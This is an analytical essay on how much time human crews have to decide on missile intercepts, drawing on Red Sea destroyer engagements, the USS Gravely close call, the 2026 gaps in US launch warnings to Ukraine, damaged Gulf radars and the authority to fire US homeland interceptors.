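A rough calculation shows that both are possible. Suppose the missile arrives at 1,400 m/s, close to Cooper's figure of about 3,000 miles an hour, and the crew wants to hit it 20 km away. With an interceptor that averages 900 m/s and a machine delay of 10 seconds, a minute's warning leaves the crew about 14 seconds to decide, and two minutes' warning leaves about 74. The first result matches Cooper's range, but it depends heavily on the assumed intercept distance. If the crew can intercept the missile at 10 km instead, a minute's warning leaves 32 seconds.

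Smith and Cooper spoke in the same broadcast, and Robertson gave nearly the same range three months later, so the officers' figures may come from a common briefing or training standard rather than from three independent measurements. None of the three said how many engagements their figures were based on.

Still, the range is plausible, since the experiments suggested roughly 8 to 23 seconds. A crew that is ready and knows the threat should be near the bottom of that range, and clearing the decks could account for some of the longer times.

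### The Gravely's close call

On 30 January 2024, a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx, an automated 20-millimetre gun that serves as its last line of defence, shot it down. American destroyers had previously stopped such missiles at eight miles or more without needing the gun, according to the CNN report reprinted in Style Magazine, *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*.

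Houthi cruise missiles fly at around 1,100 km/h, according to *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024). That is about 306 m/s, almost the same as the slowest missile in the sea-skimming example. At that speed, a missile one mile away reaches the ship in a little over five seconds.

In the example, the radar detects the missile at 27.6 km and people have 73 seconds to decide. If the Gravely's radar had detected its missile at the same distance, the missile would have been in view for about 85 seconds before the gun destroyed it. It also came within 2 km, the example's minimum safe distance. The earlier intercepts fit the calculation much better. To hit a missile eight miles away, a ship has to launch its interceptor about 34 seconds after the missile crosses the horizon. If the machines took 10 of those seconds, the crew used at most 24 of its 73.

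So the Gravely either had far less time than the geometry allows, or had enough time but some other problem. Late detection could explain it. With the example's inputs, a ship that first detects a subsonic missile less than about 5.7 km away cannot launch an interceptor in time, even if the crew takes no time to decide. Sea clutter or a weak echo could delay detection that long.

Several missed intercepts could explain the close call, as could an interceptor that failed to launch or a crew that hesitated. A single miss at the usual distance is a poor explanation, because the crew would still have had time to fire another interceptor. The missile may also have been heading for another ship and passed near the Gravely. US Central Command did not say whether the Gravely was the target, according to The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* (2024).

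The Navy has not settled the matter in public. A senior defence official quoted in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) declined to say why the ship used the gun when it carries several longer-range weapons, but rejected the idea that Houthi attacks had become more sophisticated. If that is right, destroyers had been stopping missiles of this kind for months, and the close approach is more likely due to the circumstances or something on the ship than to the missile's design.

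In CSIS's *Operations in the Red Sea* (2024), Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, then the Navy's director of surface warfare, explained why ships have several layers of weapons. A ship fires at the longest possible range to give itself "decision space", and if one layer fails, there is another behind it. This gives the crew time for a second shot rather than more time to order the first. Once a missile comes within the gun's range, that time is gone, and five seconds are hardly enough for a separate approval. The useful human decision is therefore whether to let the gun fire automatically, and someone has to make it beforehand. Public accounts do not include which mode the Gravely's gun was in.

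### Who gave the order

The decision to fire comes from the combat information center, a room inside the ship. Ziezulewicz (2025), in *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*, describes 10 to 20 sailors on watch there under a tactical action officer. The sailors on the air-warfare watch may flag an incoming missile and approve the firing orders, so the person who gives approval can be fairly junior.

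The captains described their roles differently. Smith spoke of the 9 to 15 seconds as his time to decide "as the captain of this ship". Robertson said ballistic missiles were so fast that he needed complete confidence in his tactical action officers and watch teams, which suggests that they often acted without waiting for him. Both arrangements can exist on one ship. The Carney was deployed for 235 days (Oliverio, 2026, *US Navy destroyers tested in Middle East as demands mount*). No captain can stay in the room that long, and one who needs 20 seconds to get there from his cabin may arrive after the decision.

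The captain therefore has to make many of the decisions in advance, through standing orders that tell the watch when to fire and when to call him. The Navy does not publish these orders. Robertson came closest to describing them when he told reporters that his crew had carried out all of its "pre-planned responses". In the terms used earlier, the captain was a rule-setter and the officer on watch was an approver, who had to judge whether the missile on the screen fitted the rule.

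Rules of engagement limit what a captain can order. Cooper described the American operations as self-defence, but he also said that the Houthis had aimed the overwhelming majority of their attacks at merchant ships, so the rules must have let crews fire to protect other vessels too. A missile that will miss the destroyer may still hit a tanker behind it. The rules can settle beforehand whether the crew may fire at it, but during the engagement someone has to work out where the missile is going.

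A ballistic missile is fairly easy to identify. An officer told Ziezulewicz that when a missile comes out of Yemen at a missile's speed, he knows what it is. Slower objects are much harder, because drones fly like aircraft and an aircraft may be friendly. To identify one, the tactical action officer does a "hook and look", selecting the unknown track and checking it against other evidence. A former destroyer captain said this was hard with two aircraft and very hard with 15 aircraft plus missiles and drones. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two of the Navy's own jets for missiles and shot one down. Investigators concluded that the cruiser's captain had low situational awareness.

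False radar echoes make the work harder. The former destroyer captain described "leaders", long streaks on the display that look like something moving towards the ship at 780 knots and then vanish. He blamed them partly on sand in the air. A 500-knot minimum speed, like the one in the Ship Self-Defense System's sample doctrine form, would not exclude such an echo. Crews get used to deleting them, and he worried that "you could end up dropping a missile". A watch officer who waits to see whether a streak disappears loses seconds he would need if it were real.

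The time needed to decide also depends on whether the equipment works. In TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, Navy officers say that a fault in how the Aegis combat system handled friend-or-foe identification affected ships across the fleet, not just the Gettysburg. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. The Gettysburg's watch did not know that its identification equipment had failed, so extra seconds would have helped only if they had used the time to question the display.

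### What practice changed

Robertson said that his sailors' responses became instinctive and that most of their anxiety came after the first engagement, before they had learned the pattern of the attacks. Other crew members told the Navy that they were nervous at first and then fell into a rhythm. The crew therefore probably became faster, but the Navy has not published times for an early and a late engagement, so outsiders can't tell how much faster.

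The Carney is usually credited with 51 engagements, but it is unclear whether that figure counts individual objects or separate fights. If it counts objects, a large share came from two days. The ship shot down 19 drones and missiles on 19 October and another 14 drones on 16 December, according to Task & Purpose's *Sailors on USS Carney recall tense night of combat*. If it counts fights, the crew averaged one every three or four days over six months. Frequent short fights would give the crew more practice at reacting in the first few seconds after a sudden alarm.

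Crews also learned to recognise signs that an attack was coming. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the carrier group in the area, told *60 Minutes* that his ships would detect a Houthi reconnaissance drone and then face a missile five or ten minutes later. The crews worked out that the Houthis were using the drones to aim. From then on, when the watch spotted a drone, it had several minutes to prepare, including time to get people off the deck. The decision budget does not include those minutes, because they come before the ship detects the missile.

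Ships also sent their engagement data to the United States, where tactics instructors reviewed it and told each crew that it had acted correctly or what it could improve. Pyle said the instructors passed the lessons to the next ships to deploy. Defense Daily (2025) reports that forces in the Red Sea used this feedback loop 55 times in 15 months, and that a ship took about 48 hours after a fight to send its data. The reviews can improve radar settings and the rules a crew sets beforehand, but they are far too slow to help with a missile already in the air.

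Pyle also credited about $6 billion of spending on training over ten years. The Navy increased that spending after the Mason came under missile attack in the same waters in 2016. Simulators off the American coast can now show a watch team the kind of attack it will face in the Red Sea. Smooth engagements are some evidence that the training worked, but the crews were also gaining combat experience, and the two effects are hard to separate.

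A crew's speed may not last, because when sailors leave, the ship keeps its written rules and settings but loses their habit of working together. The former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that sailors who train together often leave for new posts before the ship deploys, and that it is "a miracle" to keep one team together from basic training to deployment.

### The campaign up to late 2026

The Houthis attacked merchant ships 140 times and American warships 170 times in the 15 months to January 2025, Cooper said in a talk reported by Defense One (2025). A ceasefire between Israel and Hamas had then stopped the attacks for some weeks. They resumed, and the Houthis sank two merchant ships in July 2025 and fired at a tanker at the end of that summer, according to AFP's *Yemen's Huthis say they targeted Red Sea ship with missile* (2025).

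A ballistic missile can also force a crew to decide whether to turn the ship. The carrier USS Harry S. Truman lost a fighter jet over the side while the ship was manoeuvring to avoid one. In an investigation released in December 2025, the Navy partly blamed poor communication among the crew, Task & Purpose reports. At 30 knots, a ship covers about 900 m in one minute and 1.9 km in two. That could be enough to escape a missile that flies to a fixed point, but not one that can track the ship and steer towards it. To use the time, someone has to order the turn early and warn the people on deck while others are deciding whether to fire.

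In 2026, the United States went to war with Iran, and most of its destroyers in the region moved elsewhere. Oliverio reports that two were in the Red Sea and 13 in the Arabian Sea on 14 September. Bahtic (2026), in *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*, reports that the destroyer USS Spruance shot down four anti-ship cruise missiles and 12 drones during its deployment, but gives no distances or decision times for these interceptions.

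The Houthis are now also fighting Saudi Arabia. They claimed a ballistic missile attack on a Saudi ship in July, according to Al Bawaba's *Houthis claim ballistic missile strike on Saudi ship in Red Sea* (2026), and later claimed another on a Saudi military ship and four escorts. On 25 November, they said they had hit the ports of Jeddah and Jazan. Al-Monitor's *Houthis say hit two Saudi ports in response to coalition strikes* (2026) reports that the Saudi-led coalition confirmed a hit on Jazan but was still trying to determine the type of projectile.

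The ground war could leave ships less time to respond. In mid-November, forces opposed to the Houthis withdrew from the Bab al-Mandab Strait, the southern entrance to the Red Sea, according to Xinhua's *Houthis claim fresh strikes on Saudi Arabia amid battlefield gains in Yemen* (2026). The strait is about 20 miles (32 km) wide, so a ship in the middle is about 16 km from either shore. A subsonic missile fired from the nearest point on either shore would arrive in 53 seconds. Even if the radar detected the missile at launch against the echoes from the land behind it, the crew would have about 34 seconds to decide, instead of 73, using the same inputs as the sea-skimming example.

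### Gaps in the record

The published Houthi missile speeds cover only part of the range of threats. The cruise missiles are subsonic, and the ballistic missiles reach about Mach 5 on a high arc that a ship can see from far away. The record therefore doesn't test the 18-second budget for a Mach 2.5 sea-skimmer or the 3-second budget for a Mach 5 one. Cooper called the weapons very sophisticated, while Tom Karako, who interviewed Pyle for CSIS, said the Houthis and their Iranian backers were "not the big league" compared with China.

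The crews were also unusually ready. One officer told Ziezulewicz that a ship runs as if under attack the whole time it is in the Red Sea. Response times there are therefore closer to a crew's best than to its ordinary performance, although months on alert also tire people.

Almost all public information about these engagements comes from the Navy or from officers speaking with its permission. Robertson declined to discuss specific weapons. The Navy blotted out the screens in a photograph taken in the Carney's combat information center during the 19 October fight, and it redacted names and punishments from the Truman reports. It has good reasons to hide reaction times from people shooting at its ships, but as a result outsiders get round numbers from crews that succeeded.

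Late and missed engagements are the most likely to be absent from the public record. Central Command announced that the Gravely had shot down a missile, but the distance became public only because officials spoke to CNN. A missile that passes a ship without hitting it leaves no visible damage, and the Navy does not have to say whether the crew failed to fire, fired too late or missed. In early 2025, the former destroyer captain thought it "lucky" that no American warship had been hit.

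## Warning time gained and lost through remote sensors

In the Red Sea, destroyer crews gained five or ten minutes of warning once they learned that a missile usually followed a reconnaissance drone. A remote sensor can provide warning more reliably, because it can detect the missile before the defender's own radar can. How much of that warning people can use depends on how precise the information is and how fast it arrives.

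### Alerts, cues and firing data

Defenders learn from an alert that a missile is in the air, roughly where it came from and perhaps where it is going. That is enough to sound sirens or clear a ship's deck, but not to judge a particular track.

To point a radar, a cue has to place the missile inside a patch of sky that the radar can search in a second or so. The defender's own radar then finds the missile sooner than it would have without the cue, and the rest of the engagement runs as usual.

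Data good enough to fire on must also guide the interceptor until its own seeker finds the target. Suppose the seeker switches on 10 km from the target and covers a cone four degrees wide (illustrative values). The cone is about 700 m across at that distance, so the data can misplace the target by at most 350 m. A target flying at 850 m/s covers that in 0.4 seconds. Software can correct for a known delay by projecting the track forward, but an unnoticed delay of half a second would make the interceptor miss.

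### Satellites that detect launches and satellites that track

American launch warning comes mainly from infrared satellites about 36,000 km up, which detect a rocket's hot plume. Once the rocket burns out, a ballistic missile cools and becomes much harder to detect. According to TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call*, the existing satellites warn of launches but do not track the weapon through its flight. Fast hypersonic gliders are a partial exception because they stay hot, but the satellites cannot locate them accurately enough for defenders to fire on them.

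Satellites in low orbit could do better because they are closer. A satellite 2,000 km from the missile receives over 300 times as much of its infrared light as one 36,000 km away. It also locates the missile more precisely, because an error of ten millionths of a radian in the measured direction shifts the estimated position by 20 m instead of 360 m. A single satellite measures only a direction, so two have to observe the missile at once to fix its position.

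The drawback of low satellites is that continuous coverage takes dozens of them, because one orbiting at 1,000 km is above the horizon for at most about 18 minutes at a time.

The United States has two programmes to track missiles from space. The Missile Defense Agency launched two prototypes of its Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor (HBTSS) in February 2024, aiming to produce data good enough to fire on. The Space Development Agency, which builds large satellite constellations for the Space Force, launched its first eight tracking satellites in 2023 and 2024. Neither programme had taken over the warning job by late 2026. In October 2026, *Weltraumgestütztes Frühwarnsystem für ballistische Raketen*, published by the German trade publication hartpunkt, still described American space-based warning as resting on the Space-Based Infrared System, whose satellites date from 2011 onwards.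 Most defenders therefore get only an alert from satellites and still need radar for the tracking data to fire on.

### What a raised or distant radar adds at sea

Launch-detection satellites help little against a sea-skimmer, whose small booster burns only briefly. Navies instead raise the radar or borrow one nearer to the attacker. The horizon formula gives the gain. For an aircraft at 7,500 m and a missile at 5 m, the horizon is

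$$R_h = 4.12\,(86.6 + 2.2) \approx 366 \text{ km},$$

compared with 27.6 km for the ship's own antenna. The next table shows how many seconds different sensors add to the ship's warning in the sea-skimming example. The sensor heights and positions are illustrative.

| Sensor | Detection distance from the ship | Added at 300 m/s | Added at 850 m/s | Added at 1,700 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second ship, 40 km towards the attacker | 68 km | 133 s | 47 s | 24 s |
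| Drone or tethered balloon at 500 m | 101 km | 246 s | 87 s | 43 s |
| Aircraft at 7,500 m, radar range 150 km | 150 km | 408 s | 144 s | 72 s |
| Aircraft at 7,500 m, limited only by the horizon | 366 km | 1,128 s | 398 s | 199 s |

The last row is an upper limit, because the aircraft's radar has to pick out a small missile among echoes from the sea, and its detection range is likely to be well short of the horizon.

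A NATO paper estimates that one early-detection concept would add 15 to 90 seconds of warning. For a missile flying at 850 m/s, that means detecting it 13 to 77 km farther out. By the formula, a sensor about 57 to 530 m above the water would be high enough. This gain is modest compared with what an aircraft offers, and a small drone could plausibly achieve it.

The aircraft also has to be in the air when the attack comes. If each flight spends four hours on station, a navy needs six flights a day to keep one radar in the air around the clock, or about 1,400 flights over a deployment as long as the Carney's.

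Suppose a remote sensor finds the 850 m/s missile 60 seconds before it crosses the ship's horizon. The latest launch time stays the same because it depends on when the missile arrives. If the ship receives only an alert, the crew can get ready but still has only 18 seconds to judge the actual track. If the ship receives a track with speed, height and course, the crew can start judging at once and has about 78 seconds, even if the ship cannot fire until its own radar finds the missile. Data good enough to fire on adds almost nothing to that thinking time, but it gives the ship the chance to launch before the missile comes over the horizon.

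The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability lets several ships share tracks accurate enough to guide an interceptor. The ships exchange their radar measurements, and each computes the same track from them. If the target is below the launching ship's horizon, that ship's radar cannot illuminate it, so the interceptor must home on the missile by itself or get its guidance from another unit.

### Why a Patriot battery near Kyiv needs a cue

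A ballistic missile reaches Kyiv in two to four minutes, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, quoted by Fenbert. He said all information about launches and launch preparations came from partner countries, probably from satellites. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has said that only the United States supplies launch data on ballistic missiles.

The aviation expert Valerii Romanenko told NV, a Ukrainian news outlet, that this data helps a Patriot crew aim its radar, which covers a sector of only 90 degrees (*Patriot batteries struggle to down Russian ballistic missiles without U.S. alerts* (2026)). With advance warning, the crew can turn the radar towards Bryansk, Kursk or occupied Crimea and wait for the missile.

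One radar cannot watch for missiles from Bryansk, Kursk and Crimea at once, because their directions from Kyiv are too far apart. Bryansk lies about 40 degrees east of north, Kursk about 70 and Simferopol, in Crimea, about 155, a spread of some 115 degrees. A radar that covers Bryansk and Kursk misses missiles from Crimea, and the crew has no time to make a decision about those unless another radar detects them.

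A cue also helps a radar that already faces the right way. Suppose the beam is one degree wide, and the radar searches a band 10 degrees high across its whole sector, spending a hundredth of a second on each position. One complete search takes nine seconds. If a cue narrows the search to a patch 10 degrees square, the radar can cover it in one second, or it can still take nine seconds and spend nine times as long on each position. Detection range grows with the fourth root of that time, so it rises by about 70 percent, for example from 150 km to 260 km. Against the glider that starts its dive at Mach 5 in the earlier battery example, the crew would have nearly two minutes instead of 55 seconds.

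An alert from a remote sensor has to arrive quickly. A missile that flies 300 km in four minutes is halfway to the city after two. If the battery's radar is pointing the right way and can detect the missile at that distance, an alert that takes more than two minutes to arrive gives the crew no new information. If the radar is pointing the wrong way, even an earlier alert may not leave time to turn it. In that case, a warning of launch preparations is more useful than a report of the launch.

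### The missing warnings of October 2026

Russia struck Kyiv with ballistic missiles on the night of 12 October and again the following evening. Zelenskyy said that Ukraine's partners had given no warning, according to UA.NEWS's *How do missile early-warning systems work* (2026), and more gaps in warning followed.

| Attack | Warning from partners | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October | None | Bad weather (American officials); halt in sharing (Zelenskyy) |
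| 13 October | None | Halt in sharing (Zelenskyy) |
| 14 October | Missing for part of the day | Halt in sharing (Zelenskyy) |
| 18 October, 11 p.m. | None | "Technical reasons" (Ukrainian Air Force) |
| 19 October, 3 a.m. | Received | |

US Secretary of State Marco Rubio also spoke of a software problem "a few nights" before 19 October, without saying which attacks it affected.

Zelenskyy says Washington suspended the data for three days, reportedly because Ukrainian drones were hitting Russian oil refineries, and then resumed it. On 18 October, he told NBC that the sharing had been "de-blocked", according to Ammon News' *Rubio denies US paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (2026). Rubio replied the next day, "There's been no pause." President Trump had also said the sharing continued. A Ukrainian news report, *США знов не попередили Україну про балістику на Київ* (2026), quotes Rubio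 as saying the software problem concerned Ukraine's early-warning system and that US European Command was looking into it. The report also cites a Washington Post story that American intelligence had warned Ukraine's embassy of a possible cut-off if the refinery strikes continued.

American officials had earlier blamed bad weather for not warning Kyiv of a ballistic strike on 12 October, according to RBC-Ukraine's *США не попередили Київ про вчорашній удар балістикою через погану погоду* (2026). Kommersant's *Politico* (2026), a Russian summary of Politico's reporting, adds that officials in Kyiv did not accept this excuse and feared other motives.

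Cloud alone is a weak explanation for missing a launch. A missile that accelerates at 40 metres per second squared climbs through 10 km, above most cloud, in about 22 seconds. To fly 300 km it needs a speed of about 1.7 km/s, which it reaches after about 43 seconds, so its plume should be visible from above for the second half of the burn. These rough figures suggest that cloud would delay detection rather than prevent it. Weather could more easily hide preparations on the ground or disrupt a communications link.

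The evidence for a deliberate halt is the reported threat and the timing, but a Ukrainian official's statement gives some support to a fault. Yuriy Ihnat, the Air Force's spokesman, blamed "certain technical reasons" for the missing data on the ballistic wave at 11 p.m. on 18 October, and said that specialists were working with Western partners on the problem (NV, *Allies gave no warning on 11 PM Kyiv ballistic strike*, 2026). That wave came hours after Zelenskyy had said the warnings were back (Katola, *Kyiv gets no warning of the first of two Russian ballistic waves*, 2026). A halt may also have caused the first gaps and a fault the last one. Zelenskyy announced on 20 October that the warnings had been restored (Murdoch, *US restores ballistic missile warnings to Ukraine*, 2026).

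Several monitoring channels contradicted the reports of silence, saying the United States had warned Ukraine in time on the night of the 19th (NV's *Rubio cannot confirm whether Ukraine missed U.S. warning before Kyiv strike* (2026)). Ihnat's account may reconcile the two versions, since a warning did arrive before the second wave.

### Whether the warnings changed anything measurable

That night comes close to a natural experiment, with one unwarned and one warned strike on the same city four hours apart. Ihnat gave the margin for both as "roughly one minute". At 11 p.m., the Air Force had posted an alert based on its own information, and Ihnat said Ukraine has radars and electronic-warfare equipment that can detect launches. At 3 a.m., the Air Force's central command post had to process and verify the partners' data before the sirens sounded.

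The American warning seems to have gained Kyiv's residents no time that night, but this conclusion rests on two rounded figures from one spokesman, and the missiles may have come from different places. The minute also appears to apply to the public alert. A Patriot battery might receive the data sooner or might wait for the same verification, and the Air Force has not said which.

Comparing interception rates would be more useful, but Ukraine has not published separate rates for warned and unwarned attacks. The Air Force reported shooting down four cruise missiles and 243 drones that night, but no ballistic missiles from either wave, even when there was a warning.

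The monthly totals show no effect either. October, the month with the gaps, had the most interceptions of the three autumn months in The New Voice of Ukraine's figures, although the November count stops at the 24th. *How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?* (Axe, 2026) puts October's interception rate at 7 percent, close to the 8 percent estimated for the three months together.

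These figures cannot show that warnings are useless. The gaps covered only a few days of the month, and many launchers were short of interceptors throughout. The number of missiles is also too small. If 20 missiles arrived without warning and the usual interception rate was 8 percent, there would be nearly a one-in-five chance of no interceptions even if warnings made no difference. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 8 percent from one of 4 percent would take more than 500 missiles in each group.

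Romanenko says that late or missing data forces crews to fire more interceptors at each missile. Firing patterns support his claim, because a crew that detects a missile late has no time to check whether its first shot hit and has to fire a salvo instead. He gave no interceptor counts, however, so this also remains a prediction.

### The damaged radars in Jordan and Qatar

Early in the Iran war of 2026, Iran attacked the radars that warn the Gulf states, Israel and American forces of missile attacks. TWZ concluded in March that Iran had destroyed an AN/TPY-2 radar in Jordan and damaged a much larger AN/FPS-132 in Qatar. The AN/TPY-2 normally serves a THAAD battery but can also feed data to Patriots. Only 16 existed, each costing $250 million to $300 million. The radar in Qatar is a fixed early-warning installation whose three faces together cover 360 degrees. Iran hit at least one face, apparently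 on the first day of the war.

By a rough calculation, a defender that loses a forward radar could lose up to six minutes of tracking on a ballistic missile that flies 1,500 km, about the distance from central Iran to Israel. The simple flight-time formula gives such a missile just over nine minutes in flight. A radar near the launch area could track it for most of that time, but a radar at the target that first detects it 600 km away can track it for only the last three minutes. The defender would still get a satellite alert about a minute after launch, and surviving radars on land and at sea could fill part of the gap. For a missile that flies only 300 km across the Gulf, a forward radar adds much less, because a local radar has a line of sight almost from launch.

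It is unknown whether warning times fell. TWZ reports claims, which it calls very much unconfirmed, that damage to American radars had delayed alerts of Iranian missiles. It traced the claims to a report attributed to Israel's Channel 14 but could not find the original. In April, photographs showed burnt components and wiring inside the Qatari radar. The Aviationist (2026) noted that the photographs did not show whether the radar still worked in a degraded mode, and that other sensors in the region could make up for part of the loss.

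Responsible Statecraft's *Iran wipes out US-Israeli radars & sensors, changing course of war* cites reports that at least 10 American radar sites were hit, and infers that some Iranian missiles got through because defenders detected them late. Its best evidence is the damage to Dimona, near Israel's main nuclear facilities, which Israel would presumably defend even if interceptors were scarce. It also mentions that Iran damaged an early-warning aircraft at a base in Saudi Arabia.

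The inference is plausible but weak, because missiles can get through even when they are detected on time. The same article cites reports that Israel had used as much as 80 percent of its most advanced interceptors in three weeks. Interceptors can also miss, and a large attack can overwhelm the defence. A rough test would compare the time between sirens and explosions before and after the radars were hit, but the article does not give those times.

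### Where the extra seconds go

A remote sensor, like a faster machine, gives people more time to decide only if the system waits for them. Suppose the ship with 60 seconds' extra notice of the 850 m/s missile can fire on the remote data. If its system launches as soon as it is ready, people have no more time to consider the first launch, but the interceptor meets the missile 36 km away instead of 9.8 km. If checking each result takes three seconds, the system has time to fire four interceptors in sequence instead of two.

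The ship could instead keep to two shots in sequence and leave the whole minute to the crew. The officer would then have 68 seconds for the first decision instead of 8. By the earlier estimate, a person needs roughly 8 to 23 seconds to understand an ambiguous track and choose, so the added minute gives the officer ample time for a decision that 8 seconds would barely allow.

If each shot has a 70 percent chance of a kill, 0.8 percent of missiles get past four shots and 9 percent get past two. A captain who expects real attacks and sees no airliners nearby has good reason to prefer the extra shots. Near a busy air route, it is better to use the minute for identification. A compromise is to fire early at tracks that are plainly missiles and use the added time to identify the doubtful ones.

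Romanenko says that American doctrine starts the interception sequence when satellites register the launch, before the battery's own radar has found the missile. Even if the crew fires no earlier, it can use the extra time to turn the radar, ready the launchers and call a senior officer while the missile is still far away. Public sources do not show how American or Ukrainian batteries divide this time, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it is left for the person who approves the shot.

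### False alarms and lost links

Sensors that detect launch preparations sometimes trigger warnings of attacks that never come. Beskrestnov explained that satellites detect activity at a launch site, the sirens sound in Kyiv, and then Russia does not fire. Residents lose a night's sleep, and a battery with a 90-degree radar can leave another direction uncovered when it responds to a false cue. Crews that receive many false cues may respond more slowly to a real one.

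Defenders can reduce false alarms by waiting for a second sensor to confirm the first, as the Ukrainian command post does when it verifies partner data. Waiting uses up some of the time the first sensor gained. TWZ warns that losing radars leaves fewer ways to check whether a track is real, when there may be little time to decide. Damage to one radar can therefore delay the decision or make it less reliable.

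Networks can also spread a mistake. If one ship labels an airliner hostile and four others accept the label, the five matching displays may look like five pieces of evidence when they are only one. A crew needs to know which sensor produced a track and whether any other sensor detected the object independently.

Communications links are good targets too, because a working radar cannot help a distant battery if its data cannot get there. TWZ reported that satellite images from Bahrain pointed to damage at large satellite communications terminals, although an earlier video had appeared to show an Iranian drone destroying an American radar there. TWZ also reported that such terminals were a major target across the region.

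A broken link is most dangerous when nobody notices it, because a crew whose partners normally report every launch may take silence to mean that no missile is coming. A regular test message would show that the link works, but not that the sender is passing on everything it detects. Ukraine is now discussing European alternatives to American air-defence systems and satellite communications, according to Euronews' *Rubio denies there was any pause in US intel sharing with Ukraine* (2026). Until it has another source of launch warnings, its batteries need a plan for when none arrive, including which way each radar should face.

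## Who may order an intercept in homeland missile defence

Unlike the Patriot crews near Kyiv, a crew defending the United States against an intercontinental missile has time to call a general, who can perhaps call the president. The time available for these calls depends mostly on how long the interceptor has to fly.

### The minutes in a midcourse intercept

The existing homeland system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. According to Sankaran and Fetter, satellites would start tracking a North Korean missile within seconds of launch, and ground radars would continue tracking it after its rocket burned out.

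According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bullet Vs. Bullet* (2009), the data then reaches the White House, the Pentagon and US Northern Command (the Colorado headquarters responsible for defending the homeland) almost simultaneously. Screens there show a fan of possible targets, which narrows as the track improves. Computers in Alaska and Colorado select interceptors, and then a person has to decide whether to fire.

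According to the magazine, a missile aimed at Honolulu would take 23 minutes to arrive, leaving the head of Northern Command fewer than 20 minutes to confer with the defence secretary or possibly the president. The actual decision time would be shorter, because the interceptor also needs time to fly. The next table subtracts the interceptor's flight time for Honolulu and for Boston, which a North Korean missile would reach in about 40 minutes, according to the American Physical Society.

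| Minutes after the missile's launch | Honolulu | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Track good enough to act on | 5 | 5 |
| Latest interceptor launch | 9 | 26 |
| Latest intercept | 21 | 38 |
| Impact | 23 | 40 |
| **Decision budget** | **4 minutes** | **21 minutes** |

All the inputs except the impact times are illustrative. The interceptor flies for 12 minutes at an average of 6 km/s, covering about 4,300 km, roughly the distance from Alaska to a late intercept on either path. Tracking takes five minutes because nobody can reliably predict where a missile will land until its engines stop, and North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds in a model by the American Physical Society (2025).

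For Hawaii, then, someone in Washington would have to answer the phone, understand the situation and reply within about four minutes. The 21 minutes available for Boston would allow a short conference. If the commander also wants time to fire again after a miss, a second 12-minute interceptor flight would cut Boston's time to about 9 minutes, and Hawaii would have no time for a second shot.

In a December 2008 test, an interceptor launched from California hit a target 29 minutes after the target took off from Alaska. The test showed that very different radars could together produce one accurate track. But the organisers had planned the shot, so it doesn't show how quickly leaders would agree to fire.

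American officers told the magazine in 2009 that they might see signs of a launch days or weeks ahead, partly because North Korea's liquid-fuelled missiles took time to fuel. A president could use that time to decide in advance whether to intercept that launch. North Korea now also has the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, which needs no fuelling before launch, so early signs are now less dependable.

### Who holds the authority

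Two crews of five soldiers are always on duty, one at Schriever Space Force Base in Colorado and one at Fort Greely in Alaska. Their commanders described the work in Breaking Defense's *Here's how the soldiers assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles* (2022). The Colorado crew looks ahead to the wider battle while the Alaska crew handles the immediate one, and either can take over if the other drops out. Both crews spend the first four or five hours of a 12-hour shift practising on simulated attacks, and can switch to real operations within seconds.

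Crews need permission to fire interceptors. According to the U.S. Army's field manual for these units, *Army Global Missile Defense Operations* (2023), software works out the best firing solution, but soldiers control the release of interceptors. Once a threat meets the engagement criteria, the crew's director asks a "weapons release authority" for permission to make the system "weapons free". The permission covers the current threat, so the director need not ask again for each interceptor. During the battle, operators can change how many interceptors go to each object. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, the Colorado brigade relays the permission to the battalion in Alaska.

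Public sources suggest that the commander of Northern Command gives the order to intercept. Under the Army manual, that command directs homeland engagements. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Admiral Timothy Keating, an earlier commander, told reporters that he was ultimately responsible for missile defence, although his staff were still working out the procedures for firing. Both interceptor units have also belonged to Northern Command since October 2023, and the command said the change did not alter their mission (U.S. Northern Command, 2023).

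It is less clear how freely the commander can act. In Fox News' *What would happen if North Korea fires a missile at the US*, Tom Karako of CSIS said "the authority is given in advance. It's predesignated." In the 2009 account, the commander first confers with the defence secretary or the president. Both can be right if the president has delegated the decision but expects a call when there is time. The Army manual supports delegation in general terms. It requires senior commanders to authorise subordinates in advance to act during an attack, under planned guidance and rules of engagement, because there is too little time to sort out command relationships once the attack begins.

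North Korea's missile launches in July 2009 prompted much discussion between the defence secretary and his senior commanders about who could release interceptors. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control*, the policy was already clear for a missile heading for the United States. Yet Inside Defense reported that, before an expected North Korean test, Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee asked President Obama to authorise commanders to use the missile defence system if the launch endangered the United States or its allies. Perhaps they did not know of a standing authorisation, or doubted that it covered allies.

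The exact conditions are not public, including whether the commander must try to reach the defence secretary before firing, and whether the authority is always in force or begins only with an alert. It is also not public whether a deputy or crew director may fire if the commander is unreachable. This matters most for Hawaii, where a few failed phone calls could use up all four minutes.

Which commander decides also depends on where the missile is heading. In 2009, the Pacific commander decided whether to defend targets in his region outside Alaska and Hawaii. The 2023 manual gives Northern Command the lead for all US territories, so responsibility for Guam appears to have moved there. In the first minutes of a flight, the possible targets could include both Japan and Guam, and the two commanders might not yet know whose decision it was. The manual's remedy is to settle such cases beforehand.

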